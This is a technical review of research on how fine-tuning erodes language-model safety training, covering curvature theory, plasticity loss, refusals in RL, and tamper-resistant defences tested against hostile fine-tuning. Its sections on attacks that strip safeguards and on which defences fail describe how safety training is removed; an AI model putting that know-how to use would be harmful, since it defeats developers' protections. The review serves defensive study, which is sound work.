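A model at the minimum of its safety error has a safety gradient of zero, so no task gradient can conflict with the safety gradient at the first step. Any damage to safety must come from curvature, which makes the safety error rise with the square of the change in the weights, as in the approximation Ung and colleagues used.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues use this to argue that checking the first gradient gives false reassurance. Harmless fine-tuning often damages safety, though they begin with a reason one might expect it not to. In a model with n weights, a random update has on average only d/n of its squared length in any d chosen directions. With 8 billion weights and 100 safety-critical directions, that is about one part in 80 million, but real updates are not random.

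Their explanation requires three conditions. The curvature of the safety error must be concentrated in a few directions, and the task gradient must start out almost perpendicular to them. The third condition, called curvature coupling, is that the task gradient turns towards those directions as training proceeds. If g is the first task gradient, H the matrix of second derivatives of the task error and t the training time, the weights move by approximately

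Δ(t) ≈ −t g + ½t<sup>2</sup>Hg

The first term barely moves the weights in the safety-critical directions, but the second can. When it does, that movement grows with t<sup>2</sup>. The safety error depends on the square of the movement, so it grows with t<sup>4</sup>.

An invented example with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Suppose only y matters for safety, both weights start at zero, and the task error is −x + 0.1xy. The first task gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. The gradient for y is 0.1x, so y starts to move as x grows, and it reaches about −0.05t<sup>2</sup> by time t. If the safety error is 50y<sup>2</sup>, doubling the training time from t = 1 to t = 2 multiplies that error by 16, from 0.125 to 2.

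The paper calls such damage "structurally inevitable", but that is true only if all three conditions hold, and the third assumes much of what the argument is meant to explain. The team did not measure curvature coupling in a language model because the calculation required too much computation. The theory also assumes that the aligned model already matches its safety targets perfectly, although an appendix relaxes this assumption.

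The proof also has a gap. It shows that the safety error is at least a term proportional to t<sup>4</sup> minus an error term of order t<sup>3</sup>. Early in training, t<sup>3</sup> is larger than t<sup>4</sup> (0.001 compared with 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so this lower bound can be negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee any safety error. The fourth-power law holds in the two-weight example because the safety error there is exactly quadratic, but the proof doesn't establish it for language models.

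A fourth-power curve also starts slowly and then accelerates. In the SAMSum experiment by Qi and colleagues, most of the damage came in the first 10 steps, so any slow start must have been very short.

### Does the argument defeat projection?

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from safety-critical directions gives only temporary protection unless the projection tracks those directions as they change. They cite *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) as an example of this kind of defence. SafeGrad and NeuronGuard recompute the safety gradient at every step, so the objection applies much less to them.

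The main theorem describes training without any projection, so it doesn't show that a fixed projection fails. In the two-weight example, removing the y part of every update keeps y at zero however long training lasts. A fixed projection fails only if the safety-critical directions move, and the paper treats that movement as a small correction to its main result.

Evidence is mixed on whether safety neurons move during fine-tuning. When Gao and colleagues identified them once instead of every 200 steps, the success rate of an attack that disables such neurons rose from 4% to 29%. But NeuronGuard is designed to spread safety to new neurons, so ordinary fine-tuning might move them less. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, which suggests more stability.

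In one of two tests of their theory, Springer and colleagues estimated the curvature of the safety error from 100 safe answers and found that it was concentrated in a few directions. An estimate from 100 gradients can show curvature in at most 100 directions, so some concentration is guaranteed. Guo and colleagues provide a control because they used 100 examples each of refusals and science questions. The steepest direction in each part of the model accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science. Refusals tend to resemble one another, which could explain some of that difference.

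In the second test, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets to see whether movement into high-curvature directions predicts harm. They scored each change in the weights by its overlap with those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated ordinary tasks from openly harmful answers and from bad medical and financial advice. It did not clearly identify 100 harmless Alpaca examples that researchers had previously selected as especially damaging, even though training on them raised Llama's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5. The score therefore missed the clearest case of severe damage from harmless content, which the theory is meant to explain.

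The score also did not track harmfulness under LoRA. Two of the LoRA runs did no measurable damage, and Llama's harmfulness was 1.10 both after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries and after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

### Does safety have its own directions?

Defences based on projection would do the least harm to other skills if safety depended on directions in the weights that those skills did not use. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared the weights of each base model with those of its aligned version and identified the directions in which the weights had changed most. They did the same with base models they had trained only on safe answers.

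The team then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful answers, and kept or removed the part of each update that lay in those directions. Removing the directions reduced harmfulness and mathematical skill together, and skill fell faster than when the team removed random directions. If the directions were specific to safety, removing them should have reduced harmfulness more than skill.

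Keeping only part of the update led to the same conclusion. Training on the mixture raised the share of mathematics problems Qwen2.5-1.5B solved from 47% to 60%, and its harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16. When the update was kept only in the half of the directions that alignment had changed most, the results were 55% and 1.80. With a random half, they were 52% and 1.68. The alignment directions contributed more than random ones to learning both mathematics and harmful behaviour.

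The team also compared the main directions of different updates. The greatest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics, although harmful training might be expected to overlap most with alignment, which it undoes. In the models trained only on safe answers, the greatest overlap was between mathematics and safety training. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping patterns in the models' internal states.

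*AsFT* (2026) seems to disagree, because it finds a useful safety direction in the same kind of weight difference. Moving an aligned model's weights along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions largely preserved safety, but moving them perpendicular to that line quickly damaged safety, so the method penalizes perpendicular movement during fine-tuning. This also looks like the opposite of Springer and colleagues' advice to keep updates out of the directions that matter for safety.

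These findings could be consistent if the line runs along the floor of a narrow valley, with safety changing slowly along the floor and quickly up the steep sides. The steep directions would then be the ones to protect, and the change in weights during alignment would be a poor guide to them. Ponkshe and colleagues would have searched the wrong directions, but their result would still count against any defence that relies on weight differences.

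Gradient surgery doesn't need a direction that only safety uses, because it removes one direction at a time and later training steps can make up the lost progress on the task through other directions. Ponkshe and colleagues removed large sets of directions from a finished update, so the model could not adapt. This may be why their method reduced the model's skill so much, while SafeGrad reduced it very little.

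### Conflict and the cost of earlier safety training

Conflict measures how much task progress a developer gives up to keep a model safe during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning gives up none, because it never computes a safety gradient. In the example with gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2), it takes the full task step, whatever happens to safety. Task progress falls by 2% only if the developer chooses to protect refusals.

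Earlier safety training could make the task itself harder to learn only by moving the model to a worse starting point, such as one where the task gradient is smaller or the useful directions are more sharply curved. The inner product of the two gradients doesn't measure whether the starting point is worse. A model without safety training also has a safety gradient, probably a large one because the model refuses so little, and that gradient might conflict with the task even more.

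Yi, Gao, Guo and their colleagues all started from models that already had safety training, so their results can't show whether that training had made the task harder.

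## Can earlier training leave a model less able to learn?

Earlier training can leave a model less able to learn. The clearest cases involve very long training, either trillions of tokens of pretraining or dozens of passes through the same examples. In one small experiment, though, earlier training made later learning faster. None of the main studies used safety data in the earlier stage, so they don't show whether safety training makes later tasks harder to learn.

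### From small networks to language models

Researchers usually measure plasticity in one of two ways. They can record how quickly a network learns each new task in a sequence, which is a fair measure only if the tasks are equally hard. Or they can copy the network at intervals and train each copy on a task from outside the sequence. By either measure, a network has lost plasticity if the same amount of training improves it less than before.

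The first reports of this problem in artificial networks appeared around 2000. In 2020, Ash and Adams studied warm-starting, or continuing to train a network that has already learned from part of a dataset. The warm-started network was less accurate on new examples than a network trained on the whole dataset from scratch. Their comparison resembles the one needed for safety training, because it includes a network that skipped the earlier stage.

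In later work on continual learning, Dohare and colleagues found that networks trained for a long time on changing versions of a handwritten-digit task gradually became worse at learning new versions, and that the decline began earlier in smaller networks. Lyle and colleagues also found that larger networks were more robust to this decline. Most of this research used small networks and images, so it did not show whether language models would also become less able to learn.

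*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested GPT-style models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. The models trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. They repeated this sequence with fresh text for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured the area under its prediction-error curve, where a larger area means slower learning.

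Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The decline began straight after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter one. Larger models also benefited more from the other languages before the decline began. The team fitted this formula to the onset:

T = 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × P<sup>0.83</sup>

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token stages before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by about 77%, so larger models last longer, but not in proportion to their size. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. But it rests on eight models, two of which fit it poorly, and the second prediction is for a model 22 times as large as any they tested.

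The onset is the point where a model learns Vietnamese best. Past that point it learns less well, but it can still learn. The 27-million-parameter model had seen 320 billion tokens before it became worse at Vietnamese than it had been after its first cycle. The measure also combines learning speed with any head start, since a model that begins with a lower error gets a smaller area even if it learns no faster.

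Plasticity eventually declined even without sudden changes of language, in three of the smaller models that the team trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. The 27-million-parameter model lasted longer on the mixture than with sudden changes, training on 475 billion tokens before it did worse than it had at the first test.

None of the team's internal measurements reliably tracked the decline. The weights tended to grow, and in the 53-million-parameter model more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of inactive units stopped rising while learning continued to get worse. Some attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, came to focus on almost nothing or spread their attention almost evenly, sometimes before the decline and sometimes after it.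 Developers therefore can't yet diagnose lost plasticity from a model's weights or activity alone.

### Too much pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but the fine-tuned versions did not. After the same fine-tuning on assistant conversations, the model with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored about 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions than the one with 2.3 trillion. They didn't find this effect in 7-billion-parameter models with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

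Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that both results fit the predictions of 1.8 trillion and 9 trillion tokens. But one decline near the predicted point and one model that hadn't yet declined are a weak test of the formula.

The OLMo-1B copies came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later copies differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove that difference, the team pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise increased error on web text more in models with more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

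Choosing the best learning rate for each model only partly solved the problem. With enough extra pretraining, performance still got worse on the new task for two of the six fine-tuning datasets, and on web text for four.

The team's theory explains how a better model can become more fragile. It uses a simple linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the error by σ<sup>2</sup>, but it also gives later disturbances something new to damage. If those disturbances are random changes of size γ, and d is the number of inputs, the error after the disturbance changes by at least

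(2dγ<sup>2</sup> − σ)σ

Suppose 2dγ<sup>2</sup> is 0.5. A pattern of strength 1 gives −0.5, so learning it can still help after the disturbance. A pattern of strength 0.2 gives +0.06, so the network would have performed better without learning it. The network learns weak patterns last, which is why additional pretraining eventually does harm.

This fragility is different from being unable to learn. An overtrained model's weights may change readily, but each change damages more of what the model already knew. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* describes such models as shifted towards plasticity, meaning they are more prone both to learn new things and to forget old ones. The lower score on following instructions is a loss in the later task, as happens when a model loses plasticity, but the lower score on science questions is closer to forgetting.

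The learning-rates paper attributes the problem mainly to the drop in learning rate near the end of pretraining, rather than to the number of tokens. In SmolLM3-3B, measured sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then sharpness and forgetting both rose suddenly. The evidence is correlational, but if the explanation is right, the learning rate at the end of safety training might matter as much as the number of examples.

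A model's score before fine-tuning can also be a poor guide to its score afterwards. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In a 1-billion-parameter model with long pretraining, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining error, but 0.3 gave the best reasoning scores after fine-tuning. Models with more weight decay than usual also did better after safety training, one of the 12 later tasks, so pretraining choices can affect how well a model learns to be safe.

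### When SFT leaves less for RL to improve

Most safety training comes after pretraining, so experiments on the later stages are more relevant. The most detailed of these, *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trained EvoLM-4B on worked mathematics problems for either 2 or 32 epochs (passes through the data). It kept the learning rate constant after the start of each run, so only the length of training differed. Both models then had the same RL, which rewarded correct final answers.

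The table also includes the 32-epoch model after the team applied the remedy described in the next part. The average gives equal weight to five mathematics tests and three tests of other knowledge and reasoning.

| EvoLM-4B | 2 epochs | 32 epochs | 32 epochs plus remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 before RL (%) | 15.2 | 15.8 | 12.0 |
| MATH-500 after RL (%) | 25.7 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| Average before RL (%) | 9.1 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
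| Average after RL (%) | 17.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 |
| Gain in the average (points) | 7.9 | 4.9 | 12.1 |

The model with more SFT scored slightly higher than the other model before RL but lower after it. A developer who chose between them by their scores before RL would have picked the one that ended up scoring lower.

Before RL, the models differed most clearly in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. Entropy was 0.184 after 2 epochs of training and 0.024 after 32. If there were only two possible tokens, those values would correspond to probabilities of about 95.5% and 99.6% for the likelier one. Counting a MATH-500 problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded raised the 32-epoch model's score by 11.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the 2-epoch model.

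If nearly all of a model's answers are the same, RL has few alternatives to reward. After the SFT stage reduced its training error to 0.002, the model could reproduce its training examples almost perfectly, but its answers varied less.

The longer-trained model had larger gradients throughout RL, yet its weights changed less, possibly because the gradients kept changing direction and successive steps partly cancelled out. The team describes the model as being in a sharper region of the loss, where large gradients don't produce useful progress.

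The mathematics result is convincing for this model, but 32 epochs is an extreme amount of SFT, chosen to provoke the problem. Results were mixed when the team trained Qwen3-8B as a customer-service agent. After RL, the model with excessive SFT scored 70.3% on retail tasks, while the model with moderate SFT scored 78.3%. On airline tasks, the model with excessive SFT scored higher, 19.9% against 16.1%, although the paper's text says it did worse on both.

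### Averaging and resetting the weights

The team's remedy, called Rejuvenation, begins by averaging the weights of the over-trained model with those of its base model:

θ<sub>fused</sub> = αθ<sub>over-trained</sub> + (1 − α)θ<sub>base</sub>

With α = 0.5, this halves every change that SFT made. The second step targets the neurons that contribute most to the model's overconfidence. The team finds the tokens where the over-trained and base models differ most in entropy, and estimates how much each neuron raised the score of the chosen token. It then resets the top 1% of neurons for each of those tokens to their base values.

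The treated model began RL with the lowest average in the table and finished with the highest. Averaging alone raised the final score from 14.9% to 17.0%, which matched the model with 2 epochs of SFT. Resetting 1% of neurons added another 0.5 points, but this benefit is less certain because it depended on how many neurons the team reset. The final score was 16.7% when they reset 0.5% and 15.6% when they reset 4%, both lower than with averaging alone.

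The full remedy slightly improved even the 2-epoch model, from 17.0% to 17.6%. The model lost some of the mathematical skill it had just learned, with its mathematics average falling by 1.1 points, but its average on the other three tests rose by 2.2 points.

Averaging worked, which suggests that the lost plasticity was at least partly reversible. But averaging a safety-trained model with its base model would also halve the changes that taught it to refuse. A developer could instead average it with a model that had the same instruction training but no safety examples. This would leave the instruction training mostly intact but could still weaken refusals.

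### When earlier training speeds up later learning

More training doesn't always reduce a model's plasticity, or ability to learn. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) borrows a method from animal experiments in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one can control them. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a simple game in which the model chooses A or B twice.

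One copy of the model usually earned a reward when it chose B and then A, and rarely otherwise. The other received the same sequence of rewards whatever it chose. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens. Schulz measured each copy's average improvement from its own starting score, so that a head start would not count as faster learning.

The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved by 4.02 points more than their partners, and were ahead in all eight pairs. Both groups reached nearly the maximum score after 16 updates, so the earlier training affected how fast they learned but not their final scores.

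Schulz added copies that received no rewards in the first game, to test whether controllable rewards had helped learning or uncontrollable rewards had harmed it. Copies with uncontrollable rewards learned about as fast as those without rewards, while copies with controllable rewards learned faster by 3.81 points. Most of the difference therefore came from the benefit of controllable rewards. In another comparison, copies trained by SFT on the successful copies' answers gained 3.35 points over the copies without rewards. Practice on consistent answers could therefore explain much of the benefit, even without RL.

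In a second experiment, both copies in each pair got the same answers and the same number of rewards, and differed only in which answers were rewarded. The copies whose rewards followed a rule learned a new three-step task faster, by 8.67 points on average, and were ahead in all 16 pairs.

This is good evidence that more earlier training doesn't necessarily slow later learning, but the setting was very different from ordinary post-training. Schulz trained only parts of the last four layers of a small model, on button games, and the later game in the first experiment closely resembled the earlier one. Safety training also rewards a consistent pattern, refusing harmful requests and answering others, but these experiments don't show whether practicing that pattern would help a model learn mathematics or medicine.

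### Inability and refusal

A safety-trained model might make little progress on a later task because it refuses to attempt it. This could look like lost plasticity even if the model can still learn as well as before. It is most likely in RL, where the model has to produce a good answer before training can reinforce it.

Liu and colleagues used a common form of RL called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, eight in their mathematics experiments. It scores each answer relative to the others. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, give the usual formula:

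A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for one answer. If A<sub>i</sub> is positive, training makes that answer more likely. When all eight answers earn the same reward, none is better than the average, so the reward provides no learning signal for that group.

Suppose a model refuses a harmless request 90% of the time and refusals receive no reward. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all eight are refusals is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%, and the model would learn nothing from such a group. If half of its non-refusals were also wrong, only 5% of its responses would receive a reward, and 66% of groups would contain no correct answer. An equally skilled model that never refused would get all eight right or all eight wrong in less than 1% of groups.

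The model in this example could still learn. Whenever it gave a correct answer, training would make similar answers more likely and refusals less likely, so progress should speed up. But at a refusal rate of 99%, 92% of groups would contain only refusals, so learning could start very slowly.

These refusal rates are much higher than the averages researchers have measured. In the cyber-defence competition discussed earlier, models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit". If every request had the same 30.5% chance of being refused, fewer than one in 10,000 groups of eight responses would consist entirely of refusals. But if a model always refused some requests and never refused others, 30.5% of groups would carry no signal. The refusal rate for each prompt therefore matters more than the average.

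A model can also fail to improve on problems simply because they are hard, even if it isn't refusing and hasn't lost plasticity. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found that RL on mathematics mostly strengthened solutions the model already produced often, and helped little where correct solutions were rare. Learning some problems also made correct answers to others less likely. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the models were less likely than before training to find at least one correct solution in 256 attempts.

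SFT can help distinguish refusal from an inability to learn, because the model doesn't have to attempt the task first. If a safety-trained model learns as fast from SFT as a similar model without safety training, but learns more slowly in RL, refusal is the more likely cause. If it learns more slowly in both, lost plasticity becomes more plausible.

### Looking for lost plasticity after safety training

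There is some reason to check whether earlier training leaves a model less able to learn. Shen and colleagues measured the entropy of four aligned models' replies to 1,000 attempts to get around their safety training. Refusals had lower entropy than harmful replies in every model.

| Average entropy per token | Refusals | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
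| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

The team suggests that repeated practice at refusing concentrates a model's predictions on a few standard responses, which lowers their entropy. EvoLM-4B also had low entropy before its small gains from RL, so safety training could conceivably make a model less able to learn in a similar way.

The resemblance is limited. Even the lowest entropy for refusals is about 20 times the 0.024 measured in the over-trained mathematics model, although the two kinds of text are hard to compare. Refusals also tend to use stock phrases, which are easy to predict with or without excessive training. A model with low entropy on refusals may still have high entropy on mathematics, so its entropy on the later task would be more informative.

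A useful test would compare the aligned model with one that had the same training except for the safety examples. Before training on the later task, warning signs in the aligned model would be lower entropy on that task and less benefit from repeated attempts. During training, they would be larger gradients with smaller changes in the weights, and slower improvement from the model's own starting score. The test should tune both models over the same range of learning rates, since Springer, Goyal and colleagues showed that a poor choice can exaggerate the problem.

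The most important sign that safety training had left a model less able to learn would be a lower final score after the same amount of later training. If more training closed the gap, as it did in the button game, the safety training would have slowed learning without limiting what the model could learn. Slow learning can also be deliberate, since some defences are meant to make a model hard to fine-tune.

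One study does include safety data in the earlier training. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in four supervised fine-tuning stages and tested how well a copy could learn a new task after each one. The score fell from 71.0 for the original model to 69.4 after general instructions, 66.8 after mathematics, 64.9 after code and 60.7 after safety training. The 4.2-point drop after safety training was the largest of the four, and the entropy of the model's predictions also fell most at that stage.

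This is suggestive, but safety training came last in the chain, so its effect may depend on all the training before it. A short return to training on general instructions raised the score to 65.2, so much of the loss from the safety stage was reversible. The paper also describes a chain that begins with safety training, but its tables don't include scores after each stage for that order. Comparing those scores with scores for the same chain without the safety stage would show much more directly whether safety training makes later tasks harder to learn.

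## Does making safety hard to remove also hinder harmless fine-tuning?

Some methods that make safety hard to remove also stop a model from learning harmless tasks. Others still allow at least some harmless fine-tuning, but in tests so far, none of these has also withstood a wide range of hostile fine-tuning. Researchers call these methods tamper-resistant training, and a model trained with them is a hardened model.

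### Why developers want resistance

A developer that runs its own fine-tuning service can screen customers' data and mix in safety examples. It loses that control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can then train the model on any data, including examples of harmful behaviour. The developer also cannot recall the weights, as *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes, citing the International AI Safety Report. Any protection therefore has to be in the weights before release. Ordinary safety training gives little protection, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone even state-of-the-art methods within dozens of training steps.

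A model that could not learn anything new would resist hostile training perfectly, but it would defeat much of the purpose of releasing weights, which is to let others adapt the model to their own work.

### Four conditions for a hardened model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) set out four conditions for judging these methods:

- Resistance: hostile fine-tuning does not push the model's harmfulness above a limit that the developer chooses. Resistance is strong if this holds however long the training lasts, and weak if passing the limit only takes more steps than an attacker can afford.
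- Stability: before any further training, the hardened model does harmless tasks about as well as the original.
- Generalization: resistance extends to harmful examples that the developer did not use in the hardening, ideally including different kinds of harm.
- Trainability: the hardened model can learn a harmless task about as well as the original, in a similar number of steps.

Stability and trainability are easy to confuse. A hardened model might solve mathematics problems as well as before and still be unable to learn a new task. Testing trainability requires much the same comparison as measuring how much earlier safety training worsens later fine-tuning, but the hardened model is compared with a model that has had ordinary safety training instead of none.

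The paper calls trainability optional because a model can resist attacks without it. But it also says trainability is useful in practice, because people who can't do harmless training will have a motive to remove the defence. In February 2024, the team searched Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found 267 models labelled "uncensored", some of which had legitimate uses such as writing fiction.

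The team demonstrated the conditions on Llama-2-7b-chat. They trained it to refuse harmful questions and, at the same time, to assign lower probability to harmful answers. After 75 steps of hostile fine-tuning, its replies had an average harmfulness of 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's before any attack. By then its sample replies were gibberish, so the score doesn't show that the model was still refusing.

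The harmless task was to turn sentences about video games into structured records of each game's name, genre and platforms. The original model did this very badly without training, which left plenty of room to improve, but the hardened model seemed unable to learn the task from 300 examples. Its predictions on ordinary web text had not become worse, so it appeared to be stable but not trainable. The team presents this as an illustration of how to run such tests, not as a robust result, and the resistance failed under some other training settings.

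### A hardened model that learned economics

A more elaborate method gave a better result. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, which rehearses attacks during safety training. In each round, it simulates up to 64 steps of hostile fine-tuning and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, training minimizes

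λ × L<sub>resist</sub>(attack(θ)) + L<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

where L<sub>resist</sub> is low when the attacked model is still uncertain about hazardous material, and L<sub>retain</sub> is low when the model before the attack still handles ordinary text well. The weight λ sets how much resistance counts.

The team used TAR to keep hazardous knowledge about biology or chemistry out of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Then they fine-tuned the hardened models on economics texts and tested them with multiple-choice questions, some of which served as a proxy for the hazardous knowledge.

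| Accuracy (%) | Economics, before | Economics, after | Hazardous field, before | Hazardous field, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened for biosecurity | 59.7 | 64.7 | 28.1 | 30.1 |
| Hardened for chemical security | 58.6 | 62.8 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

Random guessing would score 25% on the hazardous questions, so the models learned some economics without regaining much of what TAR had suppressed. This shows that a hardened model can still learn something harmless. It doesn't show that hardening left learning unimpaired, because the team did not fine-tune the original model on the same texts. If the original had risen from 68% to 72%, for example, the hardened model would have gained more points but still finished 7 points behind.

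Some of the 5-point gain in economics may have come from recovering lost knowledge, because hardening for biosecurity had lowered the model's general accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%. Economics is also a weak test by the standard of the 2024 conditions. They call for tasks that a model does badly without training, and this model started at nearly 60%.

Economics also has little in common with biosecurity, so a laboratory that fine-tunes a model on virology is much more likely to be affected by the defence than one that fine-tunes on economics. Tamirisa and colleagues warn of a similar problem. When TAR suppressed hazardous knowledge after an attack, the model's general accuracy was also low. Harmless users must therefore keep hazardous material out of their data, or their fine-tuned model may perform poorly. It would be hard to guarantee that virology data contains no such material.

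The cost in general ability depended on how strongly the team weighted resistance. These are the results for biosecurity, with the last column averaged over the team's simulated attacks:

| | General accuracy (%) | Hazardous accuracy after attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| TAR, λ = 1 | 62.5 | 39.9 |
| TAR, λ = 4 | 54.7 | 35.2 |

The lighter setting lowered hazardous accuracy by 30.6 points and general accuracy by 4.8. Raising λ to 4 lowered hazardous accuracy by only another 4.7 points and general accuracy by another 7.8. A developer could therefore get most of this protection with well under half the loss in general accuracy.

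TAR worked less well for refusals. After hostile fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it, while the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The economics test did not include the refusal version, so it did not measure whether hardened refusals interfere with harmless learning.

### TamperBench and poorly tuned defences

These methods have done worse in later tests. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them hardened, against nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the most damaging settings for nearly every kind, and counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's highest harmfulness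 score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that gap came from replies that did not give a letter as the test required, but a more lenient judge raised the score only to 24%.

TamperBench fine-tunes models on harmless text from books, but it measures whether this makes them less safe, not whether they learn a new task. After this training, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.26 for a version hardened with a method called CRL. CRL therefore gave some protection against accidental loss of safety, but almost none against hostile fine-tuning.

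The results for another method, T-Vaccine, show why a test of general ability can't replace a test of learning. Llama 3 models hardened with T-Vaccine scored only about 8% on MMLU-Pro, down from around 40%. Yet when Hossain and colleagues checked their implementation on Llama-2-7B, the hardened model reached 91.2% accuracy on its fine-tuning task. This is not a clean comparison because the models differ, but a defence can evidently do well on one measure and badly on the other. Hossain and colleagues suggest that T-Vaccine's developers, who judged it by accuracy after fine-tuning, may not have designed it to work well before fine-tuning.

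Some of the damage comes from careless training. CTRL, a defence that rewrites training data to make it safer, reduced MMLU-Pro scores to about 8%. But ordinary SFT on the same data, without the rewriting, lowered them at least as much, so the defence did not cause the drop. Searching for better settings for two other defences reduced the loss of general ability in five of six cases. With one of them, Booster, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 8 points instead of 14. Even with better settings, neither defence withstood full-strength attacks.

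### Comparing hardened and ordinary models on the same task

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes the comparison missing from the economics test. Its method, PATCHER, simulates a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

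L = α L<sub>safe</sub>(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L<sub>safe</sub>(θ)

The same δ serves for up to 1,000 training steps, which makes it affordable to simulate longer attacks.

The team started from a Qwen2.5-1.5B base model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. They applied PATCHER to one copy and ordinary safety training to another, then fine-tuned both on 800 school mathematics problems mixed with 200 harmful examples. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary safety training. Across datasets of different sizes, PATCHER reduced the rate by an average of 42.9% while preserving accuracy in mathematics. Accuracy also stayed stable over a wide range of α, which the team takes as evidence that the method does not make the model less able to learn from harmless fine-tuning.

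This is the best evidence that hardening need not hinder learning an ordinary task, and the main comparisons used five random seeds. But it covers only one harmless task, and one-fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The protection weakened as the fine-tuning dataset grew, and it was much smaller when the harmful examples came from an unfamiliar source (71.4% compared with 76.1%).

Two older defences did worse than ordinary safety training in the same experiment. The attack success rate was 72.6% for models hardened with Vaccine, an earlier relative of T-Vaccine, and 91.2% for models hardened with TAR. Safety training designed to last can therefore leave a model less safe than ordinary safety training would. Poor settings might also explain these results, since TAR was developed on a larger model.

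Other reports suggest that the effect on harmless tasks varies by method. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that DeepAlign, which constrains the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs, lost accuracy on two classification tasks, SST2 and AGNews. The paper suggests that such constraints leave the model little room to learn when the answer is only a word or two. Its own method, SBR, was about as accurate as unconstrained fine-tuning on every task.

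*SLDR* (2026) describes two more methods, RepNoise and LoX, as leaving models able to learn harmless tasks. But this is of little use to a developer if the defence fails. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested RepNoise and nine other earlier defences. All ten failed against standard fine-tuning when the team varied the learning rate.

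### A defence that blocks all learning

Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, resists training by raising the curvature of the loss. High curvature, which Ung and colleagues linked to forgetting, also limits the size of each training step. In plain gradient descent, the learning rate has to stay below 2 divided by the highest curvature in any direction, or the error grows. The same learning rate applies in every direction, so very high curvature in one direction slows learning in all the others.

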